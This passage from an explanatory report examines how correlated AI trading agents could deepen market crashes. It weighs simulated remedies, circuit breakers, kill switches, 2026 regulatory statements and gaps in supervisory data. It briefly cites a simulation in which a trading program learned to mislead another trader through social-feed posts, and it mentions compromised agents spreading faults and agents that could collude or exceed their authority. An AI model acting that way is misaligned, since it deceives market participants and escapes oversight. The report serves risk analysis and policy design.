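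The cap limits the agents' trading to 10% of normal daily volume once their combined orders exceed 20%. Used alone, the cap applied on about 15% of days, but with the other two remedies it applied on fewer than 1%. The cap requires someone to know the total orders of competing firms. Kohli proposes that firms combine encrypted totals and add random noise to protect clients' privacy. In a test representing 10 million clients, the noisy total worked as well as the exact one.

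The combined remedy cut the extreme loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions. These percentages are more reliable than the size of the loss, which was 1.4% in one set of standard runs and about 1.9% in others. When Kohli made liquidity shrink much more under stress, one of three standard markets collapsed completely, while all three with the combined remedy stayed stable. The modest size of the usual losses therefore depends on market makers not withdrawing too far.

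The simulation also leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' sales. Sales spread over five days are easier to predict than immediate ones. Some traders might prepare to buy, but others might sell before the agents do, as some did when oil investors had to leave the May 2020 contract.

Developers of trading agents have paid little attention to such limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews academic designs and reports that none of those it rated has the controls that market rules already require.

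### Replaying the crash of 2020

Kohli also added the agents to real market falls, giving them control of 10% of the market. In early 2020 the 20 shares fell by 39.7%, and the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedy, they deepened it by 2.5 points (±2.6). The danger is greatest in fast crashes such as this one. In 2008, by contrast, the agents made the fall 1.5 points smaller, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached their lowest point.

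The 8.6-point figure has a stated margin of 1.1 points, but this reflects only random differences between three runs. The assumed price impact is a much larger source of uncertainty. Kohli varied Y for the general extreme loss but not for the 2020 replay. That loss was about 1.9% at the usual value of Y, fell to 0.9% when Y was halved, and rose to 3.1% when Y was raised by half. If the 2020 result changed in proportion, the agents would have added between about 4 and 14 points.

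The replay also assumes that everyone else would have traded exactly as they did in 2020, though bargain hunters might have bought more at the lower prices. The most reliable finding is that agents with common risk rules can noticeably deepen a fast crash. The 8.6 points are an illustration of this effect, not a forecast.

### The case for acting before a shared model fails

Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents cannot diversify away the risk of a fault in a model all the agents use, so the financial system must limit its dependence on any one model in advance.

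In the main illustration, the shared model fails in 3% of periods, and each failure causes every agent a loss of 1 unit. Each agent's own mistakes add 0.15 on average, so the average loss is 0.18. If the model failures were independent across agents, a large group would lose about 0.18 per agent in almost every period. With a shared model, every agent is hit in the same 3% of periods. Those periods make up three-fifths of the worst 5%, so the average loss across the worst 5% is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The numbers are hypothetical, but the reasoning applies to any fault that harms every user at once.

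Nagaraj and Lee add that monitoring cannot undo a completed trade. They therefore favour limits on trading agents that apply before an order reaches the market, such as caps on the agents' combined orders and on each agent's position size. They also recommend using different models.

Nagaraj and Lee examine what happens when a shared model fails, whereas Kohli's main simulations cover models working normally in a volatile market, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Both support a cap on combined trading. They disagree about whether varying the models would reduce market-wide selling, and only Kohli has tested this for ordinary forced selling, in one simulation.

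Nagaraj and Lee also show that using different models may not be enough. In another illustration, the agents share no model but rely more on one another in a crisis. Their average loss is 0.17, but it rises to 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods.

### Separate groups and common shocks

Separating agents into groups that cannot influence one another could contain a fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a fault can spread to 80% of all agents if each compromised agent compromises two others on average. If the agents are divided into 16 isolated groups, a fault that starts in one group can reach only 5% of all agents.

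That protection fails if an attacker starts in every group at once, or if agents in different groups can still send each other messages. In one example, each affected agent passes a fault to 0.8 others on average through technical links alone, so the fault dies out. Persuasive messages from compromised agents add another 0.4 to that average, and the fault can then reach 31% of all agents.

Dividing agents into groups also helps with crisis behaviour, but only under the demanding condition that each group has its own independent crises. In the example where agents rely on one another more under stress, the worst periods cost 0.12 more than average, and sixteen such groups reduce the difference to about 0.02. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a market-wide disturbance cannot be divided up in this way.

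In financial markets, prices connect the groups. If one group sells a share, every other group sees a lower price and higher volatility, even if nothing else links them. The quantitative funds of August 2007 were separate firms, but one fund's sales could cause losses at the others.

A shared news source can also connect groups. Ren and colleagues cite a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader that relied on the feed, and its own profit rose by about 50%. Such posts would reach every group that read the feed. Varied rule settings are more useful against such a shock because they spread out reactions even when everyone receives the same signal, much as random delays do for car chargers.

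### When different providers help

Using several providers helps most when one of them fails. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider falsely pessimistic information for five days. The index fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40% and 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false information reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% with one dominant provider and 1.3% with ten equal ones. The combined remedy roughly halved the first of these falls.

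Provider diversity therefore protects well against a faulty update or break-in at one company, but very little against a false headline that every model reads. Counting providers can also overstate the protection, because some chatbots run on the same underlying model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

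Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding in single shares, but the results support this only weakly. When agents held strong views, making advice more personal reduced the extreme moves of shares relative to the index by 15%. Having ten equal providers reduced these moves by only 5%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, and had no clear effect on the total moves of single shares.

Judging by the model's formulas, the effect is so small because about half of the models' contribution is common to all providers. Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones therefore reduces the variance of the agents' average view by only about a third. The typical combined order shrinks by a fifth, and its price impact under the square-root formula shrinks by a tenth.

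Model diversity may matter more in insurance. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) found that using too few models of catastrophe risk led to more defaults and lower profits across the industry. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses, reduced the problem but did not remove it. European rules require insurers to use certified risk models, which only a few firms supply. If a shared model underestimates hurricane damage, every insurer that uses it charges too little for the same risk, and the error is not offset by money moving between shares, as it can be in stock markets.

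### Who pays for being different

Kohli found no measurable average cost to clients from the combined remedy, but some clients could have gained while others lost. In the three-fund example, clients of the strictest fund own fewer shares and will probably earn less over many years, while clients of the least strict fund lose more in a crash. An adviser might find it hard to explain why two people with the same tolerance for risk have different limits.

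A firm that sold immediately while its competitors took five days could avoid part of the price fall caused by their later sales. A voluntary agreement to trade slowly might therefore break down in a crisis. Kohli slowed all the agents at once, so the results do not show how much a firm would gain by selling early. A common rule would remove this advantage if exchanges or regulators could enforce it.

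Choosing an unpopular model has a more lasting cost. If the model's forecasts are worse, the firm's clients lose money year after year, while the whole market benefits from the greater diversity. Nagaraj and Lee model a similar problem in cybersecurity, in which each firm spends too little on prevention and the shortfall grows with the harm that firm could pass on to others.

They propose caps on how far the financial system can depend on one provider, and a charge that rises with that dependence, similar to the extra capital requirement for the largest banks. The charge would make firms pay for using the same provider as many others, though they would probably pass some of it on to clients. It could also push firms towards weaker models. Ross and colleagues found that markets became less risky with more agents as long as the agents' shared reasoning was accurate, so weaker models could reduce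 that benefit.

If Kohli is right, such a charge would also miss much of the problem. A fund with an unusual model and a standard volatility rule would pay little, even though it would sell at the same time as everyone else.

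## Whether authorities can act in time

Charges and caps on dependence would take years to introduce, whereas a wave of automatic selling may last only minutes. Once the selling starts, authorities have to rely mainly on rules and software already in place.

### From microseconds to years

| Step | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fast trading firm's order | Less than 0.0001 seconds | High-frequency trading |
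| A language-model agent's decision | At least four minutes | TradingAgents, an open-source system of several agents |
| An automatic exchange pause | Starts within seconds and lasts from five seconds to five minutes | E-mini futures in 2010, single American shares today |
| A market-wide halt | Starts at once and lasts 15 minutes or the rest of the day | American shares in March 2020 |
| A central-bank intervention | Hours to days | The United States in 1987, Britain in 2022 |
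| An official inquiry | Three to nine months | Sterling in 2016, Treasuries in 2014 |
| A new rule | Five weeks to more than six years | American share pauses in 2010, EU rules for algorithmic traders in 2018 |

The times for orders and agents come from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. It measured TradingAgents in its fastest configuration, but simpler agents can decide sooner.

Central banks can act quickly by official standards, but markets can crash much faster. Sterling's flash crash in 2016 took 38 seconds. After the 1987 crash, the Federal Reserve issued its promise to supply cash the next morning, before American share trading opened. The Bank of England began buying government bonds on 28 September 2022, three working days after the budget announcement that set off the selling.

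Authorities can act faster if they prepare. Since January 2025 the Bank of England has had a facility that lets pension funds and insurers borrow against government bonds in a crisis, so it no longer has to design one after the crisis starts. But central banks cannot supply oil or gas. Governments can release oil from reserves, though oil from the American reserve takes about 13 days to reach the market after a president orders its release.

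Central banks and governments can limit what follows a crash, such as unpaid margin calls and failing lenders, but only controls already in place can affect its first few minutes.

### Limits before the order, and switches after it

A *pre-trade limit* blocks an order before it reaches the exchange. Suppose a broker limits a fund's software to $5 million per order and $30 million per position. The broker's system rejects a mistaken order for $50 million. If a fault makes the software keep sending orders of $2.5 million, twelve get through and the system rejects the thirteenth.

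In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The EU's more detailed counterpart for algorithmic traders, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. It requires firms to limit the price, value and number of their orders, test their algorithms, and monitor trading with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem.

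Such limits work only if a firm sets them well. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply in several countries. British regulators fined the bank two years later.

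A *kill switch* stops a system's trading and cancels its open orders. RTS 6 requires every algorithmic trading firm to have one. It cannot reverse completed trades, and a person or an automated system has to trigger it. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The firm lost over $460 million. The SEC later penalised Knight for breaking a rule on pre-trade limits that was already in force at the time.

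Neither control was designed for correlated behaviour. If a hundred funds each have the $30 million limit, together they can sell $3 billion in the same minute without any fund breaching its limit. Each fund's kill switch may also stay off, because the fund's software is working as intended.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges can respond to the combined effect of everyone's orders because they see the resulting price. American exchanges apply a *price band* to each share. For most large companies, the band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the previous five minutes, and no trade can take place outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

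A *market-wide halt* depends on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 7,000, the thresholds are:

- 6,510, a fall of 7%, which stops trading for 15 minutes
- 6,090, a fall of 13%, which stops it for another 15 minutes
- 5,600, a fall of 20%, which ends trading for the day

The 7% and 13% halts stop applying at 3:25 pm, 35 minutes before the close. Like the 20% halt, they cover shares, share options and share-index futures, so sellers cannot simply switch between these markets, as they did between futures and shares in 1987.

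EU markets law requires each exchange to be able to pause or restrict trading after a sharp price move on its own market or a related one, but the EU has no single halt tied to an index. If an important exchange stops trading in a share, it must notify its regulator. Authorities can then decide whether other exchanges should stop too, but this takes time because people make the decision.

### Whether halts calm a market

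A trading halt can help if buyers exist but need time to find cash, check the news or restart their systems, as seems to have happened in E-minis in 2010. It helps much less if buyers lack something other than time, such as storage for oil in April 2020.

Trading halts can also make investors sell sooner. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6% and an investor has to raise $1 million today to meet a margin call. If trading stops when the fall reaches 7%, the investor can't sell, but the margin call is still due. The safe choice is to sell at once, and each investor who does so brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. It works like the run on the fund with four investors.

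China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. The country had just introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

On 4 January, the first day under the rule, the index took about 133 minutes of trading to fall 5%. After the pause it fell another two percentage points in about six minutes, which would have taken 53 minutes at the earlier average pace. On 7 January the market fell 5% within 13 minutes of opening, and after the pause it traded for only about two minutes before closing for the day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the rule had produced a magnet effect and done more harm than good, though it had not been the main cause of the fall.

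The acceleration is strong evidence that something changed after the market reached the first threshold. It does not show how much of the change was due to the magnet effect, because orders also piled up during the pause and there was bad news about China's economy and currency. The design made matters worse because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to fear being locked in until the next day.

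The American thresholds are six and seven percentage points apart, and the evidence from the United States is more favourable. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the index did not reach the second threshold of 13% on any of them, although it closed down 12% on 16 March. The exchanges' own study concluded that the halts had calmed trading as intended. However, exchanges have an interest in that conclusion, the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily in the same weeks, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample.

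An older American episode looks more like China's. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the fall reached 550 points and trading stopped for the day. Some traders told the SEC that they had hurried to sell before the second halt. The two thresholds were also close together, at falls of about 4.5% and 7.2%.

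Pauses in single shares can cause a different problem. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 funds and shares. An exchange-traded fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They cannot do this safely when trading in the fund or the shares it holds is paused, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings that day. The market as a whole never fell far enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

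In theory, the magnet effect can occur even when every trader is rational. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile near the threshold and make the market more likely to reach it. Software that takes the thresholds into account could respond to the prospect of a halt sooner than people do. No published study appears to have tested whether AI agents do so.

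### A crash too slow for the band

A share can also fall a long way without leaving its price band if it falls gradually, because the band moves down with the average price. Suppose a share has been trading at $100 and then falls steadily by $2 a minute. After four minutes it costs $92. The average price over the past five minutes is $96.80, and the bottom of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96. The share has lost 8% and is still inside the band. If it had dropped to $92 in ten seconds, it would have reached the bottom of the band at about $95.

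*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested whether language-model agents could cause a crash of this slower kind. The researchers first asked three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) what to do with 300 shares in each of 108 market situations. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of those cases and Luna in 77%, nearly always all 300 shares.

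Simulated agents then traded a single stock worth $100 a share, using the probabilities measured for each model. Each agent decided once every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

The price stops falling roughly where value traders buy as fast as others sell. A programme that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should hold the price about $2.50 below value. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. Four hundred agents together own the same number of shares but can sell them within four minutes, or 500 a second, which implies a gap of more than $6. The price fell by 9.6% in that case, because the agents' orders arrived unevenly and liquidity thinned as volatility rose.

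The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents based on DeepSeek. In the last column, an outside seller causes a crash as large as the one in 2010.

| | Fake headline | Ten-minute selling programme | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price band and pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| A second source must confirm news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
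| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's trading pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline, because the five-minute average fell along with the price. In the outside crash, the pause started about twice per run and removed roughly half of the damage that the agents added.

The freeze worked best. It stopped agents from placing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without waiting for a model to reason about the fall. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%, because they sold before value traders had absorbed the earlier sales.

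The action that a loss limit triggers matters just as much. In the runs shown in the table, agents stopped trading once they had lost 3%. When agents instead sold at that point, as an ordinary stop-loss order would, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

A drawback of the freeze is that it also halts trading in calm markets. In an average calm hour, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, partly because Gemini's own purchases moved the price. But it did not trap investors after true bad news. When the share's value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of that value.

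The simulated market was thin, since $12 million of sales over ten minutes moved the price by 2.6%. It took 1,500 agents to crash a market five times as deep. The result also depends on the agents sharing a timetable, and varying their timing helps much as varied settings help with risk rules. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 still crashed it in 97%.

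A larger doubt is about who gets frozen. The simulation's value traders are exempt from the freeze, know exactly what the share is worth and never run out of money. If market makers, many of whose systems paused in 2010, adopted the same freeze as the agents, they would all stop at once, and the freeze itself would cause another correlated withdrawal. The test supports freezing agents that are net sellers but provides little evidence for freezing everyone.

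### Halts for oil, gas and power

Energy markets have their own automatic controls, and these are largely separate from the ones for shares.

| Market | Automatic control | Stops when American shares halt? |
|---|---|---|
| American share-index futures | Same thresholds as shares | Yes |
| American crude oil futures | Two-minute pause after a 15% move within an hour | No |
| European gas and power futures | Each exchange's own price limits | No |
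| European short-term power trading | Highest and lowest permitted prices | No |
| Power during delivery | Price limits, and orders from the grid operator | No |

On 9 March 2020, after Saudi Arabia started a price war, oil fell by about a quarter and American shares fell 7% within five minutes of opening. Share trading stopped for 15 minutes while oil futures continued to trade, so a fund with losses in both could sell only its oil futures during the halt.

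Linking the halts would have prevented that, but it would also have stopped refiners and airlines from hedging on a day when they badly needed to. Halting only part of a market can also cause problems, as the 2016 pause in sterling futures suggested. There seems to be no published study of whether energy and financial halts should be coordinated.

A trading halt is harder to manage in electricity markets because customers keep using power. In June 2022, after a period of very high prices, an automatic cap of A$300 per MWh took effect in several Australian states. The cap was below many generators' fuel costs, so they withdrew their offers. The grid operator ordered plants to run and on 15 June suspended the whole national market, which stayed suspended for nine days. The suspension kept electricity supplied only because the operator had the legal authority to direct generators in place of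 the market.

Price limits can also push trading elsewhere. When the EU introduced a conditional cap on gas prices in 2023, the exchange operator ICE opened a parallel market for the main Dutch gas contract in London, where the cap did not apply. Prices never met the conditions for the cap, so nobody knows how much trading would have moved.

The rules for firms also differ. The EU's revised energy-market regulation, known as REMIT, took effect in May 2024. A company that trades wholesale energy by algorithm must test and monitor its systems, set suitable trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. It must also notify its national regulator and ACER, and the regulator can ask for a description of its strategies and limits. REMIT's aims are close to those of RTS 6, but it leaves far more of the detail to the firm. Compliance with the simplest duty, notification, already looks poor on ACER's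 figures.

American futures regulation also relies on broad principles. In 2020 the CFTC dropped a detailed proposal for algorithmic traders and instead told exchanges to have rules that prevent and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading. Safeguards in oil and gas futures therefore depend largely on what each exchange and broker chooses to require.

### What officials said in 2026

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that the Bank would tend to raise any concern with the firms involved before going to regulators. That approach suits a risk that builds up over months, but it would not help during a crash.

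A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected the charge in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes the work she pointed to, which includes simulations of herding by AI agents.

In June Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, not a proposal. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to approve everything an AI agent does. This is hard to dispute, because a flash crash can begin and end in under a minute.

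A market-wide off switch for AI trading agents would have to be selective. Suppose agents that share a faulty model are selling 6,000 shares a second while agents on other models are buying 4,000. Switching off only the faulty agents would cut net selling by 6,000 shares a second, whereas switching off all the agents would cut it by only 2,000. If the others were buying more than the faulty agents sold, switching them all off would deepen the fall. An ordinary trading halt avoids this problem by stopping everyone, but that includes buyers who have nothing to do with AI.

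Hall's tone had changed by November 2026. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he had already explored two ways in which firms' AI models could endanger financial stability.

In the committee's own assessment, published on 26 November, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports the judgement that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every system worked as designed. The committee nevertheless considered the use of agents in systemically important functions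 limited, and it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

Its view of present use rests partly on an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that completed it, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Financial Times, adds that fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms responded, all reporting on their own use. The results are reassuring about regulated British institutions, but the survey did not cover anyone else.

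International work focuses on individual firms. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 sound practices for adopting AI, which cover a firm's governance and its management of AI from development to use (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*, 2026). It asked for responses by 22 July on whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI (FSB, 2026). The practices may well make each firm safer, but many firms could follow all 12 and still sell at the same time.

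American guidance has mostly applied existing rules to AI, as CFTC staff did in a December 2024 advisory. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them and make decisions that are hard to trace. These are again risks inside a firm. No American trading rule specifically for correlated AI agents appears to be in force.

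### Project Logos

Project Logos, run by the BIS with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, is the most direct official attempt to study correlation. It has two kinds of simulated portfolio manager, one that follows fixed rules and one that uses a language model (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers will compare how each interprets information, divides its money and responds to constraints.

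The comparison with fixed-rule managers is well chosen, because if they sell together just as much, the language model is not the main problem. BIS's summary of *Project Logos* also lists plans to identify what drives correlated behaviour, examine amplification under stress and test interventions. The partners intend to produce a working simulation and a report.

BIS listed Logos as ongoing in June 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The project studies how managers allocate portfolios, not how orders meet in an order book within seconds. It could therefore show whether agents try to sell the same assets, but even good results would not show whether the exchange would have time to react.

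### What supervisors cannot see

A selective kill switch works only if supervisors know which orders come from which model, and they generally do not. European transaction reports come closest to providing this information, with one code for the algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the algorithm that executed it. But each firm assigns its own codes, which do not have to identify the underlying model, its version or its supplier.

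Suppose three funds sell gas futures in the same minute, and their reports identify the algorithms used as A17, TREND-2 and 0093. To a regulator, the three algorithms look unrelated. All three might be AI agents that run on the same commercial language model, or A17 might be an agent and the other two a few lines of ordinary code. The regulator can ask each firm what its algorithm is, and will probably get an honest answer some days later.

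American records have similar gaps. The SEC's audit trail links orders for shares and options to brokers and customers, and CME has a flag for automated orders, but neither identifies which AI model, if any, was behind an order. A person who types in a trade that a chatbot recommended will look like any other human trader.

The firms themselves may not know much more. In the British survey, according to 凤凰网, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. If a supplier changes a model, a firm might in good faith keep reporting its algorithm under the same code.

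Business Quarter reports that institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Recording those facts with each order would settle who is responsible. To detect correlation, authorities would also need the model version and main data sources, recorded in the same format across energy and financial markets.

Such a record takes years to build. The SEC ordered the American audit trail in 2012 because investigators had struggled to reconstruct the 2010 flash crash, and brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020.
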